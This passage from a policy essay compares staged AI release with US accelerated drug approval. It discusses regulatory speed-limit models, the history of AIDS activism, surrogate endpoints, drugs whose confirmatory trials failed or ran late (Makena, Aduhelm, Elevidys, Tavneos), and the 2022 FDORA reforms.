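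Some lessons may still require wide use. A test on 10,000 people cannot show what happens to elections or the job market when a hundred million people use the same system, and a short test will miss harms that build up over years. But wide use does not guarantee useful lessons. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, distinguishes what a firm learns in full production from what it learns in a pilot. In production, a firm can learn a great deal about one fragile system that it will soon replace, while a pilot designed to compare interchangeable models can produce lessons that last. The model concerns a firm's own returns, but a regulator concerned with harm could similarly ask whether a well-designed test would have taught as much as wide use.

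### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that decides at each date how far to scale up a technology. The firm learns both by scaling and by waiting, and the two can interact, as when a side effect of heavy use becomes visible only years later. The firm cannot reverse its scaling, so every increase carries a risk that waiting would avoid.

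The proposed adaptive speed limit caps how far the firm may have scaled the technology by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level she would choose if she controlled the technology herself, given what she knows. Good news raises the cap, while bad news can freeze it but not lower it, because the firm cannot scale back. Below the cap, the firm pays no tax and may go as slowly as it likes.

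The irreversible version of Gans's example gives a rough illustration. With µ = 0.2, the regulator would cap adoption at about 69% in the first period, then lift the cap if no harm appeared or leave it in place at that level if harm did.

The paper's first theorem shows that when the regulator does not know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants, the adaptive speed limit gives society the best worst-case outcome of any policy. If the firm knows only what the regulator knows, no policy can do better than the regulator's own choice of path, and the speed limit achieves the same result. If the firm knows more, it may stop short of the cap. Because the firm wants to scale more than society does, news bad enough to slow it down is also bad enough for society to benefit from the slowdown.

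The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will stick to the policy. A regulator might announce a strict rule and later prefer to drop it, and a firm that expects this will plan for it. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, no other policy would do at least as well in every possible case from then on and better in some. When the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy that provides the worst-case guarantee for every way of learning and every set of preferences they allow.

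Both theorems depend on strong assumptions. They assume that the technology is either good or bad, and that more of it is always better if it is good and worse if it is bad. They also assume that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and that its payoff rises with society's but it gains disproportionately from success or bears less than its share of the harm. For example, the firm might keep all its profits and pay for half the damage. The guarantee might fail for a technology that is useful at a small scale and dangerous at a large one.

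The theorems support regulating with a speed limit, but they do not determine how high it should be. In their earlier *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo similarly concluded that the limits of a regulatory sandbox should move only when the regulator's beliefs change. They leave open who should set a speed limit, where, and how anyone would enforce it. They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, and that AI may still be some way from warranting any policy action. A regulator who agreed could therefore adopt their speed limit and set it very high.

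### Noticing harm and stopping it

Gans's argument for full release assumes that society will act on what it learns. People must notice the harm and trace it to the AI, the regulator must order a withdrawal, and the withdrawal must work. All these steps succeed in his full-release example, but if they all succeed only with probability q, the total becomes −0.38 + 0.81q, which is positive only if q is above about 47%.

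Three steps can easily fall short of that even if each is fairly reliable. If each succeeds 80% of the time, independently of the others, q is 51% and the total drops from 0.43 to 0.03. At 75% each, q is 42% and the total is −0.04, so the planner should not release the AI.

Noticing a harm is often easier than attributing it. A pedestrian's injury is easy to link to the car that hit her, though even then Cruise withheld part of what happened. A decline in students' reading or a rise in political hostility could have many causes, including several companies' models. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that regulators may struggle to measure social harms and link them to a particular developer. They see this as a reason to act before release, since later penalties will deter less. The same difficulty affects their own second stage, because the regulator has to judge whether the test group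 was harmed.

How easily a release can be reversed varies just as much. California was able to stop Cruise at once, but Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools may be unable to give up language models once students rely on them, even if the models clearly harm learning. A developer can withdraw a model from its own servers but cannot retrieve copies that people have downloaded. Even when a release can be fully reversed, withdrawing it does not help the people it has already hurt.

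### Who bears the loss

The total of 0.43 in Gans's example combines an expected loss of 0.2 for first users with an expected gain for later users. The planner cares only about the sum. If the same people use the AI in both periods, they can reasonably accept the early risk in return for the later benefit. If they are different people, first users bear a loss for the benefit of others, and whether that is fair is a moral question that cannot be settled by adding up gains and losses.

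The planner can justify a larger expected loss to first users when it considers a longer future. Suppose a safe AI brings the same benefit in every later period instead of just one. With the same discount factor, those later periods are together worth nine times the benefit of one. Release is then worthwhile for any µ up to about 0.77. At µ = 0.7, first users expect to lose 1.8 each, nearly twice what they would gain from a safe AI, but the planner should still release the AI to all of them if there is no other way to learn.

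Guerreiro and colleagues distribute the loss differently. In their main model, users foresee the harm the AI may do to them and pay only what the AI is worth to them after subtracting that harm. They break even on average as users, and the uncompensated harm spreads across the whole population. In a second version, users overlook the harm to themselves, so they pay too much and can expect to lose. They agree to buy the product without understanding the risk.

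A small test exposes fewer people to risk but doesn't necessarily improve the expected outcome for each person exposed. In Gans's example, testing on 10% of users cuts the combined first-period loss from 0.2 to 0.02, but each tester's expected loss is still 0.2.

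## Accelerated drug approval in the United States: the bargain and its successes

In the late 1980s, Americans with AIDS asked to take the early risk themselves, rather than have it assigned by a planner as in the economists' models. On 11 October 1988, about 1,500 activists gathered at the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what drugs companies may sell in the United States. They wanted the agency to speed up the research and approval of AIDS drugs (ACT UP Oral History Project, *Seize Control of the FDA*). They chanted "Fifty-two will die today", and police arrested nearly 175 of them (WETA, *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters*, 2025).

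### Why the activists had a strong case

AIDS was usually fatal and the few existing drugs did little, so even an unproven drug with serious side effects and a modest chance of working could lower a patient's overall risk. The same drug would not be worth the risk for someone who was healthy or already had a good treatment. The people demanding the drugs were also the people who would take them. "We've had to seize control of our own treatment," one organiser told The Nation in *AIDS Movement Seizes Control*.

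The FDA accepted part of this argument. In an interim rule that took effect ten days after the protest, the agency acknowledged that patients and doctors "are generally willing to accept greater risks" from treatments for life-threatening illnesses (FDA, 1988).

The activists also proposed a "parallel track", in which companies would give a new drug free to patients outside the trials while the trials continued. Their slogan was "Access AND answers", according to *Patient Rights Groups Are Learning the Wrong Lessons From ACT UP*, an article in The Nation by a veteran of the movement. Starting in 1989, about 16,000 people took the HIV drug ddI this way. But wide use was a slow way to learn. In *Access Versus Answers*, an activist's history of the period, Harrington (1996) argued that a much larger trial would have shown whether ddI worked within six months instead of three years, and would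 have made the parallel track unnecessary.

Harrington also doubted that the most vocal activists spoke for everyone with HIV. These activists tended to have good medical care and the latest information. Many other patients did not want expensive, toxic drugs without clear evidence of benefit. A request from some patients is therefore good evidence that they consent, but weaker evidence that other patients do.

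### The bargain in law

The FDA issued its accelerated approval rule in December 1992, and Congress later wrote the policy into law. To qualify, a drug must treat a serious or life-threatening condition, and its maker must show that it affects a surrogate or intermediate endpoint. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as tumour shrinkage, used in place of what matters to patients. An intermediate endpoint is a clinical effect that doctors can measure before death or irreversible harm. The effect on either endpoint must be "reasonably likely" to predict a clinical benefit. The U.S. Code (2013) also requires the FDA to consider how severe and rare the condition is and whether other treatments exist.

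*Using Accelerated Approval to Improve Drug Development* (2022), a factsheet from the biotechnology industry's trade association, BIO, emphasises that the maker must still have substantial evidence of the effect it measured. The maker has not yet proved that an improvement in that measure will mean a longer or better life.

After approval, the company can sell the drug at full price. In return, it must complete a confirmatory trial, though companies have sometimes finished years late. Since a 2022 reform, the FDA can require the company to start the trial before approval. If the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA converts the accelerated approval to regular approval. If the trial fails, or the company does not pursue it diligently, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

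Under the parallel track, patients got the drug early, but the company had to finish its trials before it could sell it. Accelerated approval lets the company start selling early too. The ACT UP veteran in The Nation regards marketing approval as the only incentive the FDA can offer companies to complete those trials.

Some officials had doubts from the start. Paul Leber, who ran the FDA division responsible for Alzheimer's drugs, objected that early access to "promising" drugs was not the same as early access to safe and effective ones (Informa Pharma Intelligence's *FDA Accelerated Approval Reg Is Inconsistent With FD&C Act*). The FDA answered similar criticism in the final rule, *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992), saying it did not expect large numbers of ineffective drugs to reach the market.

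### A measurement in place of survival

The early HIV drugs show how a surrogate can work. HIV destroys immune cells called CD4 cells, and people with fewer of them tend to become ill sooner. In one trial, patients who stayed on the older drug AZT kept losing CD4 cells, while patients who switched to ddI had gained about 15 per cubic millimetre of blood after eight weeks. The FDA approved ddI in 1991 on this evidence. A year later, Harrington writes, clinical results from the same trial confirmed that switching was better for patients, as the CD4 counts had suggested. The benefit was modest, and in rare cases ddI caused fatal inflammation of the pancreas.

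A surrogate must correlate with the outcome and also predict how the outcome will change when a treatment changes the surrogate. Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond (2026) explain this requirement in *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*, a report from a US institute that assesses the value of drugs.

Suppose 30 of every 100 patients with low cell counts die within a year, compared with 10 of every 100 with high counts. Doctors give a new drug to 100 patients with low counts, and it raises the counts of 50 of them. If a higher count itself protects patients, deaths should fall from 30 to 20. If a low count is only a sign of other damage that the drug doesn't repair, 30 will still die. If the drug does protect patients but its side effects kill another 10, 30 will also die. A trial that measured only cell counts would look equally successful in all three cases.

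Concorde, a study of early treatment with AZT, soon cast doubt on whether short-term gains in CD4 cells meant better health later. The first drug the FDA officially released under the new rules, ddC, had a weak effect on CD4 counts. Harrington reports that in the only solid clinical study of ddC alone, twice as many patients died in the first year on ddC as on AZT. The FDA approved ddC for use with AZT, on evidence he considered flimsy.

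In 1994 Harrington's Treatment Action Group and three other organisations asked the FDA not to rush the approval of saquinavir, one of a new class of HIV drugs. Other activists were furious. The group then pressed companies for larger trials that measured illness and death. Abbott ran a trial designed by the group, in which patients took either ritonavir or a placebo along with any older drugs they chose. Ritonavir halved the risk of death over six months in people with advanced AIDS, and the FDA gave it full approval almost immediately.

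Ritonavir complicates the case for surrogates. When patients are very ill, deaths occur quickly, so a large trial of a powerful drug can measure survival within months. A surrogate saves the most time when the disease is slow or the benefit is small, but patients then have less reason to accept an unproven drug. Slow diseases that do irreversible damage early are one exception.

### Years of life gained

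The FDA granted accelerated approval 278 times between 1992 and 2021. Half of those approvals had converted to regular approval, in a median of 3.2 years, according to an analysis that Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite. Some of the rest were for recent drugs whose trials were still running. The successes include imatinib, which transformed the treatment of chronic myeloid leukaemia. Merck credits accelerated approval with bringing its cancer drug Keytruda to patients about three years early.

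The most favourable estimate, published by Benedict and colleagues in 2024, is that early access to cancer drugs gave about 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022. According to its own summary (*Life years gained from the FDA accelerated approval program in oncology*), Johnson & Johnson, which sells cancer drugs, funded the study and worked on it with the consultancy Evidera.

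In *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs* (2024), Patterson and colleagues at the National Pharmaceutical Council, a research group that drug companies support, estimated how many years of life patients gained from cancer drugs given accelerated approval from 2006 to 2021. They estimated how many patients took each drug before it won full approval, then used later trials to model how much longer those patients lived than they would have on existing treatment. They included drugs that companies later withdrew. The total gain ranged from 148,000 to 368,000 years under different assumptions, and the central estimate is about three and a half months per patient.

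In *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) estimated that 178,708 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over, gained a total of 76,164 years of life from drugs approved between 2012 and 2020. That is an average of about five months per patient, so the industry-funded figure does not look inflated, although the two studies cover different drugs and patients.

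The first users lived longer on average, but the gains were very uneven. Only 45% of the Medicare patients received a drug for a use in which it extended survival. The rest faced side effects with no demonstrated survival benefit, and 17% of all the patients received a drug for a use that the maker later withdrew. Three of the 90 approvals produced 68% of the gain. The early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained.

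Both estimates also count the whole period between accelerated approval and the end of the confirmatory process as time saved, which assumes the process would have taken just as long without early approval. But patients are less willing to join a trial once they can get the drug from a doctor, so some trials might have finished sooner if the drug had not been on sale, and the true gain would then be smaller. On the other hand, some small companies rely on early sales to pay for their trials and might never have finished them otherwise.

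Conversion to regular approval does not prove that a drug extends life either. Some cancer drugs won accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017 based on progression-free survival, the time a patient lives without the cancer growing. About a third of those that later converted had not been shown to improve survival or quality of life. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) covered approvals from the same years based on any type of surrogate. Of 46 approvals with more than five years of follow-up, 19 showed no improvement in either outcome and 7 had no results yet. The FDA had relied on surrogates again in 29 of 48 conversions.

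Patterson and colleagues reply that a drug can work without beating the standard treatment by a statistically significant margin. Companies also often run confirmatory trials in patients who are less ill, where a survival gain is harder to detect. And in some trials, patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which hides part of the drug's effect. These are good reasons not to call the 19 drugs useless, but after five years nobody could tell a patient that one of them would extend her life.

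### What patients are told

The drug's label must disclose that its benefit is uncertain, but few patients learn about a drug from its label. An analysis cited by the FDA (2022) found that 27% of consumer websites for these drugs did not mention accelerated approval. Only 47% of the disclosures on the other sites mentioned confirmatory trials, so only about a third of all the websites mentioned them.

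Patients mostly depend on their doctors to tell them about a drug's accelerated approval, and doctors do so inconsistently. Dhruva, Kesselheim and colleagues (2024), in *Physician-Patient Communication about Novel Drugs and High-Risk Medical Devices*, surveyed 509 US physicians. Almost all thought patients should definitely or probably be told that an accelerated approval drug's clinical effect is unknown. Yet only half said they usually tell patients when an approval rests on a surrogate endpoint, and 52% when the FDA requires a further trial. Just under a third said the average physician in their specialty usually discloses each of these facts. The true rates may be closer to these lower figures, since people tend to flatter themselves in surveys.

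Doctors may not have the information themselves. Avi Cherla of the London School of Economics and colleagues found that the FDA told clinicians about fewer than half of the important uncertainties about new cancer drugs, including ones its own reviewers had identified, according to AJMC (2025). Patients might choose differently if they knew about these uncertainties. In a randomised survey of 1,105 US adults, Cherla told people about one of five kinds of uncertainty in a new cancer drug, and four of the five made them less likely to take it.

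Even a written warning may not make patients understand how limited the evidence for a drug is. Chen and colleagues showed 1,597 cancer survivors a disclaimer saying that a drug with a hypothetical "conditional approval" lacked full FDA approval and might be withdrawn at short notice. Craven (2026), in *Study: Patients may not understand evidentiary differences for conditionally approved drugs*, reports that 56% still believed researchers had tested the drug extensively for efficacy, and only 12% believed they had not. The disclaimer, taken from a proposed law, did not explain how weak the evidence could be, so a plainer one might work better.

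Patients can understand the trade-off when someone explains it. For *Patient Perspectives on Approval Speed vs Evidentiary Certainty* (2026), Forrest, Aggarwal and colleagues interviewed 30 women with breast cancer. Few knew that the FDA had different approval routes. Many would accept a drug with uncertain evidence if they had run out of options or it might add many years to their lives. They wanted more certainty when other treatments existed, which is the situation for most breast cancer drugs with accelerated approval. Many compared taking such a drug to being in a clinical trial.

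They had a point, but patients in the confirmatory trial have protections that other patients lack. They must give informed consent, and an independent safety board reviews the results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial. No such board monitors patients who are prescribed the same drug outside the trial. Their doctors may report side effects to the FDA, but Dhruva and colleagues cite an estimate that as few as 3% are reported. Kaltenboeck and colleagues propose that doctors obtain informed consent from these patients as well. They acknowledge that the conversations would take time that nobody currently pays for, and that a patient who has had a one-off gene therapy cannot later change her mind.

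### How far the comparison with AI goes

An early AI release has much in common with this bargain, including the weaker incentive to study a product already on sale. AI developers also use surrogates. A benchmark score stands in for a model's usefulness or safety in practice, and a developer may be able to raise the score without improving either, just as a drug can raise a cell count without prolonging life.

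The case for accelerated approval rests on desperate need, however, and most people who use a chatbot are not desperate. They could use a search engine, ask a colleague or do the task themselves. The AIDS activists' argument applies only to users with a serious problem and no good alternative, and a developer would have to show that its users are in that position.

A patient also needs a prescription. Her doctor may explain the evidence badly, but knows her medical history, can refuse to prescribe the drug and can stop it if she gets worse. Most chatbot users have no one overseeing their use in this way.

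Drugs are easier to study than AI models because they stay the same. The ddI that patients took in 1992 was the ddI that the FDA had approved in 1991, so the confirmatory results applied to it. AI companies often replace their models within months, so the results of a confirmatory trial that took 3.2 years would probably apply to a model that hardly anyone still used. But unlike drug companies, AI developers can correct a fault for all their users at once, which makes learning from use more valuable for AI, provided that the corrections work.

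Cancer researchers can also agree on what to measure, because survival is well defined and matters to almost every patient. General-purpose chatbots have no equivalent measure. A regulator could require confirmation of a narrower claim, such as that an AI tutor improves exam results, but that would reveal little about the same model's effects on a lonely adult.

The risks of a cancer drug fall mainly on the patient who takes it. The activists outside the FDA were asking to risk their own lives, whereas someone who uses an AI agent may also risk other people's money, data or safety.

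## Drugs whose confirmatory trials failed or came late

Some drugs with accelerated approval are bound to fail their confirmatory trials, and if none did, the FDA would probably be approving drugs too late. Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed people from drug companies, insurers and patient groups, who thought the system had worked even when a drug failed, as long as it left the market promptly and by the proper procedure. Several drugs stayed on the market much longer, and some never got confirmatory evidence.

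### Failed trials and slow withdrawals

Makena was a weekly injection meant to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. The FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2011, relying mainly on a single trial. The confirmatory trial's results came in 2019. According to RAPS, a society for people who work in drug and device regulation, 11.0% of women on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo. Births before 37 weeks were slightly more common on Makena, at 23.1% against 21.9%, and the babies were no healthier.

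The FDA's outside advisers then voted 9–7 for withdrawal. The FDA proposed withdrawing the drug on 5 October 2020, according to its decision on the case. The maker asked for a hearing, which the agency did not hold until October 2022. By then Makena belonged to a Swiss company, Covis Pharma, which wanted to keep selling it while running more studies. This time the advisers voted 14–1 against the drug, Medical Xpress (2023) reported. In March 2023 Covis offered to withdraw it gradually so that women could finish their injections. FDA staff wanted it withdrawn immediately, having seen no sign that stopping early did any harm, according to Fortune (2023). The FDA ordered its immediate withdrawal on 6 April 2023.

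After the trial failed, the FDA took many months to propose withdrawing Makena, and the dispute that followed lasted another 30 months. Covis could sell the drug throughout, so each month of dispute allowed another month of sales. The close vote in 2019 suggests that experts genuinely disagreed, and BioPharma Dive describes a long debate over whether particular groups of women might benefit. That disagreement was a good reason to run another trial, but ordinary sales could not settle the question, so it was a poor reason to keep selling the drug to everyone else.

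Makena was also the only approved treatment of its kind. Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, called the lack of an effective treatment tragic, especially for Black women, whom premature birth affects disproportionately. But he held that a drug's benefits must outweigh its risks for it to keep its approval. The AIDS activists' argument supports his decision, since they wanted drugs that had some chance of working, and having no alternative is not a reason to take a drug after a good trial has found no benefit.

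The evidence was less clear for Ocaliva, which the FDA approved in 2016 for primary biliary cholangitis, a disease that slowly destroys the bile ducts in the liver. By 2024, confirmatory trials had failed to show that it reduced deaths, liver transplants or other complications. A comparison with untreated patients outside the trials looked more favorable to the drug, but those patients may have differed from the treated ones in ways that affected survival. Some patients taking Ocaliva had also suffered serious liver injuries.

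The FDA's advisers voted that the evidence did not support full approval of Ocaliva. The agency refused to grant it, but left the drug on sale under the accelerated approval while it considered more data. In 2025, after finding further safety problems, it asked the maker, Intercept, to withdraw the drug, and Intercept did. Kaltenboeck and colleagues leave open whether Ocaliva should have stayed on sale that long. A short delay is easier to defend when a trial is ambiguous, but here the FDA's caution left patients taking a drug that could damage the liver, the organ it was supposed to protect.

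### Drugs approved on doubtful evidence

Biogen developed Aduhelm to clear amyloid plaques, deposits of protein in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. It had already run trials that measured patients' mental decline, and the FDA's advisers found the results too weak for ordinary approval. The FDA then switched to accelerated approval, which it granted in June 2021 because the drug removed plaques. Three of the advisers resigned after the decision.

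Accelerated approval is meant for drugs whose clinical results are not yet available, but Biogen already had results for its drug, and they were unconvincing. The people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed thought a drug was less likely to succeed when its maker used accelerated approval as a "salvage option" after falling short of full approval.

Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year for Aduhelm, and the FDA gave it nine years to complete the confirmatory trial. Medicare was stricter, announcing that it would cover drugs of this type only while more evidence was being collected. This started a debate about whether an insurer should demand data that the regulator had not. Biogen discontinued Aduhelm in 2024 and ended the trial, so patients who had taken it never learned whether it had helped them.

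Sarepta Therapeutics has repeatedly tested the FDA's standards with the drugs it sells for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that mostly affects boys. Patients cannot make meaningful amounts of dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle, and gradually lose the ability to walk. Sarepta's first drug, Exondys 51, causes the body to make a shortened form of dystrophin. People with a milder disease, Becker muscular dystrophy, naturally make a shortened form, typically at 10–50% of the normal level. This made dystrophin a plausible surrogate, and key FDA staff thought a level of at least 10% of normal would be reasonably likely to predict a benefit.

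Patients in Sarepta's trials of Exondys 51 had less than 1% of the normal level of dystrophin, and they did no better on a test of how far they could walk in six minutes. The FDA approved the drug anyway in 2016, after a sharp internal dispute. Sarepta then missed its deadline for confirmatory data and was still selling the drug in April 2026, when Kaltenboeck and colleagues published their report. In November 2025, Sarepta published results for two similar drugs. After 96 weeks, patients taking them were not significantly better at climbing stairs than patients on placebo. Sarepta still planned to seek full approval for both.

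Sarepta's gene therapy, Elevidys, received accelerated approval in 2023 at a price of $3.2 million per patient. Its confirmatory trial measured movement on a 34-point scale. Treated boys improved by 2.6 points and boys on placebo by 1.9, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some other measures improved, including how quickly boys could stand up. Families considered these gains important, but Sarepta had not designed the trial to test them. In 2024 the FDA granted full approval for boys who could still walk and extended accelerated approval to those who could not.

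Several patients later died of acute liver failure. In 2025 the FDA, under new leadership, demanded that Sarepta stop shipping Elevidys, instead of using its normal withdrawal procedure. Families protested, and the agency allowed treatment to resume for patients who could walk. Like the AIDS activists, the families wanted access to a drug for a terrible disease with few good treatments, but here parents were deciding for their children.

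Nearly 1,000 patients have received Elevidys, and its risks are now much clearer than its benefits. Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that this is common, because evidence of harm often accumulates faster than evidence of a modest benefit. A doctor will notice if a boy's liver fails soon after treatment, but can't tell whether the drug kept another boy walking six months longer, because nobody knows how long he would have walked without it.

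### Why confirmatory trials run late

In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department found that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted since 1992 still had incomplete confirmatory trials (Craven, 2022, *OIG raises concerns about accelerated approval pathway*). For 35 of those 104, about a third, at least one trial had passed its original completion date, and four were between 5 and 12 years late. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on those 35 drugs between 2018 and 2021. That share probably understates the problem, because a quarter of all the approvals dated from 2020 and 2021, and many of those trials were not yet due.

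A company has little reason to hurry a confirmatory trial once its drug is on sale. Suppose the drug earns $200 million a year and has a 40% chance of failing the trial, which would end its sales. Finishing the trial a year late then protects an expected $80 million. A successful trial might add $50 million a year by persuading more doctors and insurers to accept the drug, so the delay would also cost the company an expected $30 million (60% of $50 million). Overall, the company can expect to gain $50 million by finishing late. It would have a financial reason to finish on time only if success would add more than about $133 million a year. Medicare's decision on Aduhelm changed this calculation by making sales depend on evidence.

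Patients also have little reason to join. In a typical placebo-controlled trial they have a 50% chance of getting the drug, whereas a prescription guarantees it. A trial that needs 400 patients and can recruit 20 a month will fill in 20 months, but if three-quarters of the patients who would have joined get a prescription instead, it will take 80. Each patient's choice may be sensible, but together these choices delay the trial's results for everyone who takes the drug later.

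Some delays have other causes. Medical Economics, also summarising the inspector general's report, mentions changes in a drug's ownership and changes in the standard of care, which can make a trial's comparison treatment outdated.

Official deadlines are an imperfect measure of delay. According to RAPS, Anjali Deshmukh and colleagues examined 177 follow-up trials for accelerated approvals granted between 2012 and mid-2021 and found that 54% had missed their due date. But a company can meet a deadline that was too generous. In CenterWatch's *Nearly One-Quarter of Postmarket Trial Reports Were Late or Not Filed*, the Harvard drug researcher Jerry Avorn called the nine years allowed for Aduhelm's trial "unconscionable" and noted that nobody would have counted the trial as delayed until those nine years had passed.

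Researchers at the drug company Amgen defended the programme in a 2022 paper. They found similar numbers to the inspector general's but argued that the criticism rested on a few examples and that companies had become faster over the previous decade. More recently, Craven reported on a study of the trials that the FDA assigns when it approves drugs of all kinds. Companies had completed 76 of 88 by the end of 2023 and published most of the results. This is good evidence that most companies eventually complete their trials, but it is less reassuring for patients who have to decide whether to take a drug before the results arrive.

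### What the 2022 reform changed

Congress responded in late 2022 with the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA). The FDA can now require a company to start the confirmatory trial before approval, so that it can recruit patients while the trial is still their main way to get the drug. Companies must report on the progress of these trials every 180 days instead of once a year. The law also gave the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing accelerated approvals and created an internal council to oversee them.

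Under FDA guidance, a trial is under way if the company has begun enrolling patients, can show progress and has a realistic completion date, though the agency allows limited exceptions. In September 2025 it approved Forzinity for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease that weakens the heart and affects fewer than 150 people in the United States. The drug's developer, a small company called Stealth BioTherapeutics, had planned to pay for the confirmatory trial by selling a voucher for faster review of another drug, which it could do only after approval. The FDA let it begin enrolment in early 2026. A strict rule might have prevented the trial, but the exception recreates the risk that patients will see no reason to join.

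Cancer drugs now reach a final decision much sooner than they used to, and contested withdrawals may be getting faster too. The figures in this table come from Kaltenboeck and colleagues.

| Measure | Earlier | More recent |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to full approval, cancer drugs | 4.3 years (1992–2013) | 2.3 years (2014–2024) |
| Average time to withdrawal, cancer drugs | 9.5 years (1992–2013) | 3.2 years (2014–2024) |
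| Accelerated approvals withdrawn, cancer drugs | 6 (1999–2021) | 25 (since 2021) |
| Contested withdrawals, from proposal to decision | Avastin 11 months, Makena 30 months | Pepaxto 7 months |

FDORA cannot explain most of this improvement. It took effect at the end of 2022, so it covers only the last two years of the 2014–2024 period. The FDA's cancer centre had begun a project to monitor accelerated approvals in 2021, and more than half of the withdrawals the inspector general counted had come since January of that year. Most companies withdraw a drug voluntarily when the FDA asks. Gilead, for example, withdrew its cancer drug Trodelvy as a treatment for urothelial cancer, which affects the bladder and urinary tract, after a trial showed no survival benefit.

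If the researchers grouped drugs by the year of approval, the averages may also overstate the improvement, because they leave out slow trials that have not yet finished. Suppose that half of all trials take two years and half take six, so the true average is four. For drugs approved in 2021 and 2022, only the two-year trials will have finished by 2024, and the average so far will be two.

Only three companies have contested a withdrawal, and only one has done so under the new procedure, over Pepaxto, a drug for the blood cancer multiple myeloma. Pepaxto's withdrawal took 23 months less than Makena's but only four months less than Avastin's. The FDA had approved Avastin for advanced breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed tumour growth. Later trials found no survival benefit, partly because more patients died from the treatment itself. The FDA proposed withdrawing that use in late 2010 and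 finished a year later under the old law, so Makena's withdrawal was unusually slow even for its time.

The new procedure may still help in cases that never reach a hearing, since a company that expects to lose within months has less reason to refuse a request to withdraw. The rule about starting trials early is more promising because it deals directly with the recruitment problem, and drug companies told Kaltenboeck and colleagues that it helps. But the trials it affects are recent, so it is too early to say how many will finish on time.

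FDORA also leaves a lot to the FDA's judgement. The agency can withdraw a drug more quickly, but it still has to decide to start the process, and with Ocaliva it spent months considering more data. The law also doesn't prevent it from approving a drug on weak evidence. The HHS inspector general's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (January 2025) reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and found problems with three. The FDA had approved all three despite concerns among its own reviewers or outside advisers, and in two cases it had considered analyses that weren't in the company's original plan. Two of the three were already off the market, and the third's confirmatory trial was late.

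The HHS inspector general recommended that the FDA define which applications must go to the new council for advice. The FDA refused, and the inspector general closed the recommendation in May 2026 without any action on it. The FDA did agree to keep better records of its meetings with companies.

### Tavneos and other overdue studies

The FDA also orders follow-up studies for many products that did not receive accelerated approval. In September 2026, KFF Health News, a US news service, published *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026), which opened with the drug Tavneos. Hilzenrath counted hundreds of studies of drugs and medical devices that were behind schedule.

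Tavneos treats severe ANCA-associated vasculitis, a group of rare diseases in which the immune system attacks small blood vessels. The FDA gave it ordinary approval in October 2021, based on a trial of 331 patients that measured whether their disease went into remission, so its maker, ChemoCentryx, did not have to run the confirmatory trial that accelerated approval requires. But because the safety data were limited, the FDA ordered a study of 300 patients to look for liver damage and other harms.

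Four years after approval, the study had enrolled 21 patients. At that pace, full enrollment would take more than 50 years. By the rule of three, if none of 300 patients had a serious liver injury, the true rate would probably be below 1%. Finding no such injuries among 21 patients could rule out only rates above about 13%.

Reports of harm came from ordinary use instead. By October 2024 the FDA had identified 76 cases of liver injury in which Tavneos was a possible or probable cause, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2026). Fifty-four of the patients were hospitalized and eight died. These reports revealed a danger, including an unexpected condition in which the liver's bile ducts disappear. The overdue study was supposed to measure how common such harm is. The reports cannot be used to estimate this because doctors do not report every case and some of the injuries may have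 had other causes.

The FDA later learned that ChemoCentryx had given it only the second of two analyses of the original trial. The first, in November 2019, found no statistically significant advantage for Tavneos in lasting remission, which the drug needed to show for approval (p = 0.10, where the threshold was 0.05). Two company employees who could see which treatment each patient had received then selected nine patients for reassessment. Before sending the cases out, the company checked that reclassifying five patients on Tavneos would make the result significant. A doctor who did not know which treatment the patients had received reclassified those five, and the p-value fell to 0.01.

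Amgen, which bought ChemoCentryx in 2022, confirmed the main facts but argued that the changes corrected real errors. The FDA replied that choosing which errors to correct after seeing the results had biased the trial beyond repair. The agency learned about the first analysis only in 2025, from an expert report in a lawsuit by ChemoCentryx shareholders. A prompt safety study would have given doctors a better estimate of the risk to the liver, though it might not have exposed the manipulation.

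The FDA asked Amgen to withdraw Tavneos voluntarily, and Amgen declined, according to Citeline's *Post-Marketing Regulation & Studies*. In April 2026 the agency began formal proceedings, during which the drug could stay on sale, as Global Genes noted. Amgen (2026) filed its defence on 23 July, asking for a ruling in its favour or a hearing. The European Union revoked its authorisation sooner, in early August, according to Kansteiner's (2026) *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol*.

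FDORA's faster procedure covers only accelerated approvals, so it does not apply to Tavneos. The FDA does not appear to have made a final decision by early December, more than seven months after its proposal. The whole dispute over Pepaxto took less time. In November the White House also withdrew Heidi Overton's nomination for FDA commissioner, but analysts quoted in *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton* (Gardner, 2026) did not expect this to disrupt the agency's work.

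## Licences that expire unless evidence arrives: Europe, Japan and animal drugs

Makena stayed on sale for 30 months after the FDA proposed withdrawing it, because a US accelerated approval for a human drug lasts until the FDA withdraws it. Europe, Japan and the FDA's veterinary centre instead grant conditional authorisations, which are time-limited licences that the holder keeps only by supplying evidence. If the holder does nothing, the licence lapses without the regulator having to prove that the drug doesn't work.

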